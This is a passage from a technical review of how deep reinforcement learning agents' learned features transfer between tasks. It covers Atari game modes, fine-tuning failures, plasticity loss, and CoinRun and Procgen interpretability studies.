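| Orthogonality | The feature vectors of different states are close to perpendicular | Medium |
| Sparsity | Most features are zero in any one state | Medium |
| Non-interference | Learning about some states does little damage to estimates for others | No level stood out |

Diversity comes closest to measuring narrowness. For each pair of states, the researchers scaled the difference in value and the distance between the features to a range of 0 to 1. They then divided the difference in value by the feature distance plus 0.01, and capped the result at 1. Diversity is 1 minus the average of these ratios over all pairs. If two states differ by 0.02 in value and 0.5 in features, the ratio is about 0.04, so the pair counts as diverse. If their features also differ by 0.02, the ratio is about 0.67, and the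 features are following the value closely.

Diversity can detect features that follow the value function closely, but not states that the encoder has merged completely. Merged states have identical features, and the head computes values from the features, so their value estimates are also identical. Their difference in value is then zero, so the ratio is zero and the pair counts as fully diverse.

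Among ReLU encoders, those with low diversity and low complexity reduction clearly transferred worse. Every FTA encoder scored higher on both properties than every ReLU encoder, and Wang and colleagues think this is the main reason FTA worked so well. Part of the gap in complexity reduction may be an artefact of feature scale. The score depends on the average ratio of value difference to feature distance, so doubling every feature would improve it without adding information.

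Higher scores on these properties did not always mean better transfer. The three best FTA encoders had some of the lowest scores for complexity reduction, diversity and sparsity among FTA encoders, although these were still high compared with ReLU. Adding the five extra goals pushed FTA features towards very high orthogonality and reduced their dynamics awareness, which fits their poorer transfer. The researchers did not change one property while holding the others fixed, so these correlations do not establish what made some encoders transfer well.

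### Transfer between modes of an Atari game

Many Atari games have several modes, which researchers have used as a larger test of transfer. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and other modes add trucks, heavier traffic or vehicles that change speed.

These modes are a weaker test of the claim about reward than the maze, because they mostly change the game and leave the reward alone. Success across them shows mainly that features can cope with a changed game. In every mode of Freeway, the player scores by reaching the top of the screen. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the modes to study learning over a sequence of tasks, lists ten for Space Invaders. They make the shields move, the bombs zigzag or fall faster, or the invaders vanish for a few frames, but none changes what earns points.

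In the first experiments, agents transferred poorly to modified versions of their games. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on the default modes of four games and tested the agents on other modes without further training. In a Freeway mode that differed only in that some cars sped up and slowed down, the agent scored 15.8, about half the 29.9 of an agent trained on that mode. In Space Invaders with moving shields, the agent scored 259, compared with 754 for one trained on that mode. In some Freeway modes, agents improved at first and then got worse as they continued to train on the default mode, a classic sign of overfitting.

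A test without further training keeps the old head, so a failure may be due to the head rather than the features. Farebrother and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the networks on the new modes. After 50 million frames of fine-tuning, agents scored higher than agents trained from scratch for as long in seven of nine modes, but far lower in two modes of Hero, a cave-rescue game. In one of these, the fine-tuned agents scored 497 and those trained from scratch scored 1,425. When the first round of training included weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the fine-tuned score in that mode rose to 4,105, although scores varied widely between runs.

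In another experiment, Farebrother and colleagues came closer to isolating the features. They copied only the convolutional layers from the agents trained with weight decay and dropout, gave the later layers random weights, and trained the whole network on the new mode. In a Freeway mode with heavier and faster traffic, this agent scored 0.7, while one that started with the whole old network scored 25.4. Most of the benefit in that mode must have depended on the later layers. They suspect that fine-tuning helps there partly because an agent that starts with the old network already tends to move up, so it finds the rare reward sooner. In Space Invaders with moving shields, the two methods gave similar scores, 998 and 1,034.

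*Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) tested Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, on all 72 variants of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. Agents trained on the default game often kept a substantial part of their skill on a variant. In most variants, 10 million steps of fine-tuning improved them further and left them ahead of agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps.

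One exception shows how ignoring a detail can help. Timed Breakout works like ordinary Breakout, except that the screen shows the time in place of the score. In some versions of it, agents trained only on ordinary Breakout beat agents that had trained on the timed game for 200 million steps. They could hardly have done this if they relied on the displayed score. Either their features left it out or their policies did not use it.

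Rusu and colleagues copied the whole network, including its old head, so their gains could have come from a reusable policy. Wang and colleagues ruled this out. They trained Rainbow on the default mode of the same three games for 200 million frames, froze its convolutional layers and trained a new head on each other mode for 10 million frames. These agents generally learned faster than agents trained from scratch. In Freeway, the features transferred even to modes with trucks and much heavier traffic.

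Rainbow's encoder used ReLU, so ReLU does not always prevent transfer. Several differences from the maze could explain the better result. The frozen part of the network ended earlier and produced 3,136 features instead of 32. Rainbow also learns the whole distribution of returns, which Wang and colleagues regard as a kind of auxiliary task. The reward rule also usually stayed the same.

Rainbow's features shared some properties with the best features in the maze. Training greatly increased their complexity reduction and raised their orthogonality and sparsity. But dynamics awareness fell in Space Invaders and Breakout, and ended at a medium-to-low level in all three games. The level of dynamics awareness associated with good transfer in the maze was evidently not necessary in Atari.

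With a frozen random encoder, the agents generally could not learn the new modes. This shows that training on the default game had made the features easier to learn from, but not that random features lack the necessary information. Ten million frames is little training for an agent with such an encoder. In three of Norton's Pong runs with frozen random encoders, the set of live units settled within 15 to 30 million steps, but scores became positive only 35 to 105 million steps later.

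## Does failed fine-tuning show that features are missing?

Researchers often test an agent's features by fine-tuning its network on a second task. If the network learns that task less well than one trained from scratch, its features may have lacked something the task needed. But a network can also fail this test on a task it has just mastered, even though its features clearly contain what that task needs.

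### Moving layers between three games

Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, asked how much of the difficulty of an Atari game comes from learning features and how much from learning to act on them. They trained Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, on Berzerk, Krull and River Raid. They then copied the first two or four of its five layers into a new network, randomly initialized the rest, and trained this network on one of the three games. They froze the copied layers in some runs and let them keep learning in others. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 111 runs.

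The effect of copying layers varied widely with the new game. It made little difference in Berzerk, generally helped in Krull and mostly hurt in River Raid. Two frozen layers from Berzerk helped agents learn Krull, but in the other direction two frozen layers made almost no difference and four lowered the final score. Fine-tuning the copied layers was safer than freezing them. In River Raid, Tyo and Lipton counted negative transfer in two of six combinations with fine-tuning and in all six with freezing.

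Some runs reused a trained agent's layers on the same game. With four layers frozen, the network only had to relearn its last, linear layer. In Krull, it learned faster than a network trained from scratch and finished with a higher score. In Berzerk, it had no advantage, and in River Raid, it never learned a useful policy. But the River Raid features must have been good enough, because the original agent's last layer had used them to get high scores.

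A failed test with a frozen encoder therefore doesn't prove that information is missing either. Tyo and Lipton found the River Raid result surprising. One possible explanation is that the features suited the situations a skilled player meets, while an agent with a new head plays badly at first and has to learn from very different ones.

### Fine-tuning across ten games

In a larger study a year later, *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, Sabatelli and Geurts (2021) used two relatives of DQN: double DQN (DDQN), which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values, and DQV, which learns V alongside Q. For each algorithm, they took an agent trained on each of ten Atari games, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialized one, and fine-tuned the whole network on each of the other nine games, giving 90 pairs of games.

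They summarised each pair by the *area ratio*, which compares the areas under two learning curves:

r = (area for the transferred agent − area for the agent trained from scratch) / (area for the agent trained from scratch)

If the agent trained from scratch averages 20 points over all of training and the transferred agent averages 31, then r = (31 − 20) / 20 = 0.55. DQV agents transferred from Boxing to Fishing Derby had almost exactly this ratio. For transfer from Fishing Derby to Boxing, the ratio was −0.893, so the area under the transferred agent's learning curve was about a tenth of that for the agent trained from scratch.

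| First game → second game | DQV | DDQN |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing → Fishing Derby | 0.552 | 0.038 |
| Fishing Derby → Boxing | −0.893 | −0.545 |
| Boxing → Pong | −0.841 | 0.936 |
| Pong → Boxing | −0.083 | 0.028 |
| Ms. Pacman → Bank Heist | −0.985 | −0.173 |
| Bank Heist → Ms. Pacman | −0.089 | 0.001 |

With DQV, the ratio was negative for 62 of the 90 pairs, and nine of the 28 positive ratios were for transfer to Fishing Derby, which benefited from every other game. With DDQN, 53 ratios were within 0.1 of zero, 30 were below −0.1 and only seven were above 0.1, so transfer mostly made little difference. Similar-looking games did not transfer well. Ms. Pacman and Bank Heist both take place in mazes, but neither clearly helped the other.

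The ratios for Pong are best read with some caution, because losing scores in Pong are negative. A ratio below −1, such as −3.083 for DQV agents transferred from Fishing Derby to Pong, means the two areas have opposite signs. When the agent trained from scratch has an area near zero, a small difference produces a large ratio.

The first reward alone can't easily explain the change of sign from Boxing to Pong, because both algorithms learned from the same Boxing score. *A Controlled Study of Double DQN and Dueling DQN Under Cross-Environment Transfer* (2026) reports a similar contrast between algorithms on two simpler tasks, balancing a pole and then landing a spacecraft. Double DQN consistently avoided negative transfer, while Dueling DQN, whose head estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, consistently suffered from it under the same procedure. These differences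 could arise because the algorithms learn different features from the same reward, or because some networks cope better with fine-tuning.

### Failing to relearn a known game

To find out why transfer was so poor, Sabatelli and Geurts used Catch, a much smaller game. The agent moves a paddle along the bottom of a 21 by 21 grid to catch a falling ball, and earns 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss. They built four versions. Catch-v0 has a paddle five pixels wide, and Catch-v1 narrows it to two. Catch-v2 surrounds the ball and paddle with random pixel values, and Catch-v3 turns the picture upside down. A DQN agent trained from scratch learned to catch about 90 per cent of the balls in Catch-v1 and nearly all in the other versions.

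The researchers expected transfer between such similar games to help, but fine-tuning gave a negative area ratio for all 12 pairs, from −0.016 to −0.486. They then tested *self-transfer*, in which an agent returns to the version it has already learned. In each case they gave the last layer new random weights and trained either that layer alone or the whole network.

| What they trained | Catch-v0 | Catch-v1 | Catch-v2 | Catch-v3 |
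|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.050 | 0.141 | 0.674 | 0.059 |
| Whole network | 0.017 | −0.218 | 0.393 | −0.236 |

Fine-tuning the whole network gave a worse area ratio than training from scratch in two of the four versions. In every version, the fine-tuned agents improved quickly at first, but none ended up playing as well as an agent trained from scratch. In Catch-v2, the early gains produced a high ratio of 0.393, even though the agent ended up catching only about 80 per cent of the balls. When only the last layer could change, agents reached the best policy almost immediately in all four versions.

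The features therefore contained the information the task required, in a form a linear head could use. The agent failed only when training could also change the layers that produced those features.

Self-transfer also provides a baseline for the 12 pairs of different versions. A Catch-v0 network moved to Catch-v1 had a ratio of −0.026, while Catch-v1's own network had a lower ratio of −0.218, so the Catch-v0 features may have lacked nothing important even though the ratio was slightly negative. In Catch-v2, by contrast, the game's own network had a ratio of 0.393 and the other three had ratios between −0.121 and −0.486. Those three networks had never learned to find a ball among random pixels, so they may well have lacked useful features. Freezing their encoders and training a new head would have tested this, but Sabatelli and Geurts did that only for self-transfer.

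### A random head on trained layers

Sabatelli and Geurts suggest that the encoder and the head have to develop together. In a network trained from scratch, both start random and adjust to each other. Fine-tuning instead attaches a random head to specialised layers, and the two may never adjust well to each other.

This is plausible because the update to a feature depends on the error multiplied by the head's weight on that feature, so a bad head can push a good feature in the wrong direction. Suppose the value to predict equals a signal that is either +1 or −1. The encoder multiplies the signal by u and the head multiplies the result by w, so the prediction is right when w·u = 1. Pretraining has left u at 1, but the new head starts with w = −0.5. Because the head has the wrong sign, training in very small steps first shrinks u from 1 to about 0.87, even though the feature was correct. Once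 w turns positive, u grows again and ends at about 1.2.

The feature recovers in this small model because every example contains the same signal. In a larger network, a feature may also matter in situations absent from the new training data, where the new training won't repair the damage. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves a version of this for supervised learning, where a network learns from fixed, labelled examples. In a simplified model that starts with perfect features, fine-tuning with a random head always leaves some error on unfamiliar kinds of input. The remedy is to train the head first, with the encoder frozen, and then the whole network.

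This first stage should not last too long. If the head fits the training data perfectly, no error remains to improve the features. In experiments with classifiers, *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) found it better to stop training the head before that point.

To test their explanation in Catch, Sabatelli and Geurts combined a head that had learned successfully on frozen features with the encoder from a failed fine-tuning run. The agent improved, then got worse, then began to learn steadily. They conclude that the head was good from the start but could not work well until the encoder improved. A more direct test would have been to keep the good encoder, train a new head on it, and then continue training both. If the random head caused the damage, this agent should not have got worse.

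An agent trained from scratch also starts with a random head and learns Catch without trouble, so the random head can't be the whole explanation. Trained layers must recover from the disruption less well than random layers, or their starting weights must make good solutions harder to reach.

Some new tasks still benefit from fine-tuning. In Catch-v4, the agent earns a reward only after catching five balls in a row. An agent trained from scratch never improved, probably because it almost never earned the reward, but an agent first trained on Catch-v0 did improve. Sabatelli and Geurts attribute such gains to the new task and not to the features. Their experiment doesn't rule out that the features helped, though, since the pretrained agent already had an encoder that could locate the ball and the paddle.

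### How networks lose the ability to learn

Trained layers may recover badly because of *plasticity loss*, a decline in a network's ability to learn new targets. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this without a second game. They saved copies of Atari agents at different stages of training. They then trained each copy for 50,000 steps to reproduce the outputs of a new network with random weights on stored game screens, and recorded the remaining error.

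The targets were unrelated to any game, so the test measured how well the network could learn something new. In most games, copies of DQN, QR-DQN and Rainbow saved later in training were on average modestly worse at learning the targets than earlier copies.

A more recent version of the test expresses plasticity as a fraction. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

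plasticity = (error before training − error after training) / error before training

where training lasts for a fixed number of steps. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the plasticity is 0.8. They create each target by adding a random offset to the network's own current output. The starting error is then about the same for every network, which makes scores from different stages of training comparable.

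Shifting targets are one proposed cause. A DQN agent's targets change whenever its value estimates or its policy improve, so it has to learn a long series of slightly different tasks. Lyle and colleagues imitated this by training small networks 30 times in a row on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with new random targets each time. The networks fitted later targets less and less well, and smaller networks declined most, but networks with about a million parameters got better at fitting new targets.

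Lyle and colleagues point out that training tends to give similar features to inputs with similar targets. This may help with the current task, but it makes later targets harder to learn if they require different outputs for those inputs. Narrow features could therefore be one cause of plasticity loss, and the two explanations for failed fine-tuning may overlap.

Missing features and slow learning overlap most clearly when rewards are rare. In such games, some of the agents that Lyle and colleagues studied produced almost the same features for every screen, sometimes with values close to zero. This resembles the loss of readable facts that Anand and colleagues found in Montezuma's Revenge, although Anand's agents used PPO. An agent whose features barely differ between screens has few usable features and also learns slowly.

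*Inactive units* are another proposed cause. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained Rainbow on a repeating series of Atari games, with 20 million frames per visit. In most games, it learned more slowly and scored lower each time it returned. On its tenth visit to Alien, its weights changed only 20 per cent as much as on the first, compared with 75 per cent for an agent that had played only Alien for the same number of frames.

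The error remained large, so the agent still had plenty to learn. But in the last hidden layers, fewer than 1 per cent of the units produced an output above zero. Inactive ReLU units receive no training signal, so these layers could hardly change. The convolutional layers stayed active, so the agent may still have had useful features that its later layers could no longer learn to use.

Growing weights can also reduce plasticity, since an update of the same size changes a large weight proportionally less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists weight growth, inactive units and falling feature rank as separate mechanisms that do not always occur together. It also describes *primacy bias*, in which an agent fits its earliest experiences too closely. Too many updates at the beginning of training can impair an agent for hundreds of thousands of later steps.

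### Remedies, and what they show about the cause

The simplest remedy is a reset, which gives some or all of the weights new random values. The agent can relearn quickly from its stored experience. Other methods reset only inactive units or limit how far the network moves from its starting state. Lyle and colleagues developed InFeR, which gives the network extra outputs and penalises changes in them, so the features must still support what the network could compute before training. It improved scores considerably in Montezuma's Revenge.

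Abbas and colleagues replaced ReLU with *concatenated ReLU*, which turns each number x into two outputs, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). One of the two is active unless x is zero. With this change, Rainbow learned at least as well on later visits to a game as on the first. It still had to relearn each game, so restoring plasticity did not make it reuse what it had learned.

Researchers don't agree on one underlying cause of plasticity loss. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causal mechanisms from theory and offers a remedy based on them. Six months later, *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) still described the causes as not clearly identified, although many measurements correlate with the loss. Its experiments with PPO show that the amount of randomness in the policy has a significant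 effect.

Bordne and Biedenkapp found that plasticity loss explains only some failures, even within a single task. They trained simulated robots with SAC, a common algorithm for continuous movements, and added random noise to observations or actions. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder of the three tasks, and it helped more as observation noise increased. Plasticity fell most early in training. In the hardest noisy conditions, however, the main problem was value estimates growing out of control. Combining resets with layer normalisation, which keeps a layer's activity within a steady range, gave worse results than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

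A successful reset shows that the old weights were a poor starting point, but it doesn't show why, because a full reset removes inactive units, oversized weights, the old head and any features that were too narrow for the new task all at once.

### Failures that general plasticity loss does not explain

*Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that depended on which task came first. SAC and PPO agents trained for 3 million steps on each of three simulated robot-arm tasks, first sweeping an object into a hole, then pushing an object past a wall, then closing a window. Agents trained from scratch on the pushing task succeeded almost every time, but those that had learned to sweep first failed at it completely. The same agents then did much better at closing the window.

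A network that had permanently lost its ability to learn should have done poorly on the window task as well. The signs of plasticity loss were also mixed. Many units were inactive and the feature rank was low, but the weights were still changing a lot. Four remedies, including InFeR and concatenated ReLU, failed to restore normal success at the pushing task, but a full reset before each new task worked.

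Ahn and colleagues attribute the failure to a poor match between the tasks. They ran 780 two-task experiments, which confirmed that task order matters and showed that PPO generally suffered more than SAC. The features learned from the first reward could be responsible, but so could the old policy, since an agent that keeps sweeping may rarely discover that pushing earns a reward. Freezing the encoder and resetting only the head would help distinguish the two explanations.

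Fine-tuning can also erase useful skills before the agent can use them. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) gave a robot arm four tasks to do in order: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. The agent already knew the last two tasks, but it forgot them while learning the first two and ended up learning no faster than an agent trained from scratch.

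With an added loss that kept the agent's actions close to its old ones in situations from the earlier training, it completed all four jobs 80 per cent of the time. Both agents started with the same features, so missing features cannot explain why the agent trained without this loss failed. The effect was even larger in NetHack, a complex dungeon game. A network trained to imitate an expert program scored over 5,000 points, but only 647 after ordinary fine-tuning. When fine-tuned with a loss that kept its choices close to the original network's, it scored 10,588.

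Wołczyk and colleagues also measured how much each layer of the robot's network changed, by comparing its activity on a fixed set of situations with its activity before fine-tuning. The later layers of the policy generally changed more than the early ones. The early layers changed quickly, then moved back towards their original state as the agent relearned the last two jobs, but the later layers did not. In another test, they gave the last layer of the policy and value networks random weights before fine-tuning. With measures against forgetting, the earlier training still helped, though less than when the last layer was kept. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from the features and some from the original last layer.

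Keeping the old head has a disadvantage too, because it predicts values for the old behaviour. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies by imitation, then improved them with reinforcement learning. On six tasks, starting with a pretrained Q-network was little or no better than starting with a random one, and sometimes worse. The pretrained network estimated returns under the original policy, while fine-tuning needed estimates for the improved one. The two networks ranked actions differently even when the original policy almost always succeeded. Dong and colleagues blame this mismatch, but they didn't test whether the pretrained network was missing features.

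### Telling the explanations apart

Missing features, lost plasticity and a mismatched head all lead to poor fine-tuning, but they predict different results in other experiments.

| Experiment | If features are missing | If the network has lost plasticity | If the random head causes the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the encoder and train a new head on the new task | Fails | Works | Works |
| Fine-tune on the original task with a new head | Works | May fail | May fail |
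| Train the new head first, then the whole network | Must still learn the missing features | May fail | Works |
| Train the network on random new targets | Works | Fits them worse than a new network does | Works |
| Probe for a fact the new task needs, before fine-tuning | Fails | Works | Works |

These predictions assume that there is only one problem. They also assume that a new head can learn from good features, which was not true in River Raid. The best control for the first experiment is therefore to freeze the same encoder and train a new head on the *original* task. If a new head can learn the original task but not the new one, the features are more likely to be the cause. Trying a nonlinear head as well shows whether the information was present but hard to extract.

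Probes are most useful when run both before and after fine-tuning. If a probe can read the ball's position before fine-tuning but not afterwards, fine-tuning has damaged a feature the network already had. If it can't read the position at either time but can in an untrained network, the first round of training is the more likely cause. If it can read the position at both times and the agent still fails, the problem is probably in the head, in exploration or in the network's ability to learn. Neither Tyo and Lipton nor Sabatelli and Geurts ran such probes.

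### Which failures still point to missing features?

Most of the failures above do not show that features are missing. In Catch self-transfer and in River Raid, the features had already supported good play on the same task. The robot and NetHack agents recovered when a different training loss protected their old behaviour. Changing the activation function restored Rainbow's ability to learn a series of games. Because long training can cause plasticity loss, Halvagal and colleagues focused on early training in their Atari transfer tests.

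Sabatelli and Geurts's results on 180 Atari pairs are ambiguous. Features from Fishing Derby may lack something that Boxing requires, but we can't conclude this from the area ratio of −0.893 without a frozen encoder or a self-transfer test in Boxing. We also can't conclude from a positive ratio that the features were broad, since a pretrained network may explore better. The agents' failure on the pushing task is ambiguous for similar reasons, although their success on the window task makes a permanent loss of plasticity unlikely.

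Berzerk provides somewhat better evidence. Agents with four frozen layers from Krull or River Raid ended with lower scores than agents trained from scratch, but with only two frozen layers the difference was negligible. The early layers were evidently good enough, but the later ones had specialised in ways that a linear head could not undo, as we would expect if features for the new game were missing or hard to read in those layers. There were only three runs of each kind, and the two games also differ in their images and rules, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the first reward in particular.

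The strongest case is the maze in which Wang and colleagues changed only the goal. Their frozen ReLU encoders worked well for goals close to the original one but poorly for distant goals, even with a new nonlinear head. Fine-tuning could not have damaged the frozen encoders, and the heads were new, so they had not lost any ability to learn. The success with nearby goals also shows that the training procedure worked. The features therefore either lacked information needed for the distant goals or held it in a form too hard for the new head to extract in 100,000 steps.

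## Do generated levels or robot tasks lead agents to keep more?

Wang and colleagues' maze had the same walls in every episode, and an Atari game shows much the same screens each time. Agents may learn narrow features in these settings because the scenes hardly vary, rather than because they have only one reward. Games that generate new levels help separate these explanations, since the scenery changes while the reward rule stays the same. Agents trained on many thousands of levels form recognisable features for objects, which agents trained on a hundred levels mostly lack. But these objects affect the reward, and more levels alone give an agent no reason to represent things that don't affect it.

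### Why memorising a level stops paying

Procgen, a widely used benchmark of this kind, has 16 simple video games. A random seed determines each level's appearance, layout and starting positions. The agent sees an image of 64 by 64 colour pixels and chooses among 15 actions. Researchers train it on a fixed set of levels and test it on levels it has never seen. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) used 200 training levels per game, and *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games* (Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 500.

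When there are few levels, an agent can do well by recognising each one. Suppose an oddly shaped cloud appears in only one of 100 levels. An agent that detects the cloud can repeat the moves that worked there before, so the cloud is as useful to it as the obstacles. With 100,000 levels, the agent would have to memorise 100,000 sets of moves, and it would see each level too rarely to do so. A rule such as jumping when a saw is close helps in nearly every level that has saws, so training reinforces it far more often.

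### What an agent recognises in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The coin is the only reward. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines a PPO agent trained on the original version of the game for about 2 billion steps. The agent had no memory, so the game showed the agent's speed as two shaded squares in the top left corner of the screen.

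Because only the coin earns reward, the value estimate V is roughly the probability of finishing the level. Hilton and colleagues calculated how much each activation in a hidden layer added to V or took away from it. If A(x) is the layer's activations for screen x, and F is the part of the network that computes V from them, then

contribution of each activation = its value in A(x) × ∫₀¹ (slope of F with respect to it, at α·A(x)) dα

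The formula raises all the layer's activations together from zero to their actual values and, for each activation, adds up the change in V it causes. These contributions sum to V(x) − F(0), where F(0) is the value estimate when all the activations are zero.

The researchers then used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce these contributions to a few main features, and labelled each feature by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, they found features for coins, saws, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Features in the other layers were much harder to interpret.

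The network detected the coin, but its coin feature also responded to other things. At one point, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the feature and raised the value estimate from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step. The speed display also activated it when the agent was running right at full speed.

To check their labels, Hilton and colleagues blocked chosen features from reaching the network's later layers. Blocking the saw feature raised the share of levels that the agent failed by hitting a saw from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the saws invisible in the game, the unedited agent failed this way in 32.20 per cent of levels. Blocking the feature had only about 40 per cent of that effect, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws. A list of recognisable features can therefore leave out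 much of what a network encodes.

They did not make the same edit for the coin. Their attributions show that the coin feature affects the value estimate, but they don't show how much the policy depends on that feature. Long walls also appear at the end of every level. If reaching the end should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The reward determines only the total. This matters for understanding why some CoinRun agents ignore a coin that researchers have moved.

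### From 100 levels to 100,000

Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two agents for each size. Two researchers then judged eight features from each agent on whether the feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table shows the average of the two agents' scores and the average of the four sets of ratings.

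| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

All the agents learned their training levels almost perfectly, so training scores don't show the difference between them. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps were left. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

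The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues could sometimes guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value estimate. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, and they call the results illustrative. A feature that people can't interpret may still carry information. The agents trained on 1,000 levels completed about three quarters of new levels, which would be hard without some information about hazards. The researchers did not run probes that could have shown whether this information was missing or in an unfamiliar form.

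The researchers propose a *diversity hypothesis*, which says that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training scenes vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies how objects are arranged, and the interpretable features detected objects. But the game draws those objects from a small set of pictures, and the early layers seemed mostly to have memorised colour patterns that identify them. The researchers add that variety alone is not enough, because features must also be relevant to the task. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

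Govindarajan and colleagues tested how well reward teaches an agent visual features, without examining the features themselves. They trained some agents on ordinary Procgen screens and others on simplified screens that separated objects from the background or gave each kind of object its own label. If the simplified screens help a lot, reward alone has probably not taught the agent to pick out the relevant objects efficiently. By this measure, reward taught the necessary visual features comparatively well in eight games and comparatively poorly in the other eight.

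CoinRun was in the harder group, even with 500 training levels. This fits the results of Hilton and colleagues, who found few interpretable features in agents trained on 300 or 1,000 levels, although the two studies used different versions of the game.

Encoders trained without reward can also lose useful information. Govindarajan and colleagues trained one to predict the next frame from the motion of objects, and it helped agents only in the visually harder games. It was least useful in Leaper, where the agent has to recognise colours, because the encoder did not preserve colour. Agents trained from pixels on Leaper's reward did not have this problem.

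### Separate encoders for the policy and the value function

A PPO agent usually has one encoder for both its policy and its value function. Garcin and colleagues gave the two separate encoders to see what each would learn. They call the policy network the *actor* and the value network the *critic*.

They measured what each encoder held by *mutual information*, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

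I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y))]

The mutual information I(Z; L) is 0 if the features Z carry no information about which of 200 equally common levels L the agent is in, and ln 200, or about 5.3, if they identify the level exactly. Unlike a linear probe, it includes information in any form, however hard it is to decode. It is difficult to measure for long lists of numbers, and Garcin and colleagues estimated it from the distances between neighbouring points in samples of 4,096 steps.

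The table shows how the information in each encoder differed from that in a shared encoder, for PPO agents on Procgen.

| Information about | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive screens | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two screens are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

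A hypothetical assembly line shows why the two encoders might differ. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. It earns more for a correct decision, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. To choose well, the actor only needs to detect whether the current part is defective. The critic must predict all future rewards, so it needs the number of parts left, which depends on the level. If the agent had only the smallest set of features that predicts value perfectly, it could not distinguish good parts from defective ones, and its best policy would be to reject everything.

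Information about the level can also hurt an agent on new levels. Garcin and colleagues adapt a theorem that limits the gap between the return on training levels and the return on all levels:

gap ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; L) / N)

Here Z is the actor's features, N is the number of training levels, and the values lie between −D/2 and D/2. If the values lie between −5 and 5 and there are 200 training levels, the right-hand side is the square root of I(Z; L). It is about 2.3 if the features identify every level, and 0 if they contain no information about the level. With 20,000 training levels, the limit is only about 0.3 even if the features identify every level.

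Agents with separate encoders scored higher than agents with a shared encoder on both training levels and new ones. They also beat shared-encoder agents with four times as many parameters, so their extra capacity does not explain the gain.

The researchers also measured how much of the screens' information about the level each encoder kept. A shared encoder kept about 65 per cent, the actor's own encoder 52 per cent, and the critic's 88 per cent. Since the critic's encoder kept so much, the network's design is very unlikely to explain why the actor's lost information. This is some of the clearest evidence that training on one reward can discard information, and here the loss was associated with better play on new levels.

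By the same measure, the actor's encoder kept 90 per cent of the available information about value, against 89 per cent for a shared encoder, so it was evidently no better at extracting this information. Yet the total information about value rose by 37 per cent. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the critic influenced the policy's training so that the agent visited situations whose screens contained more information about value. The content of an agent's features therefore depends partly on which situations its policy leads it to, even when the levels are the same.

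An actor can hold more information about levels and still generalise well. PPG, a variant of PPO, periodically trains the actor's encoder to also predict value. That encoder kept about 75 per cent of the information about the level, yet PPG scored well above PPO with a shared encoder. Garcin and colleagues attribute PPG's success to training on large, varied batches of play, from which the encoder learns facts about value that hold across levels. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap, so an agent's gap can be far smaller.

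### Too many features or too few

An agent may play poorly on new levels because its features contain too little or too much. In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) call features *under-specific* when they lack facts the agent needs, and *over-specific* when they include those facts but also irrelevant ones that mislead the head. Under-specific features are narrow in the strict sense.

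To tell the two apart, the researchers split the agent's shortfall in the new scenes into two parts:

recognition regret = best return with any encoder and head − best return with this encoder and any head

decision regret = best return with this encoder and any head − the agent's actual return

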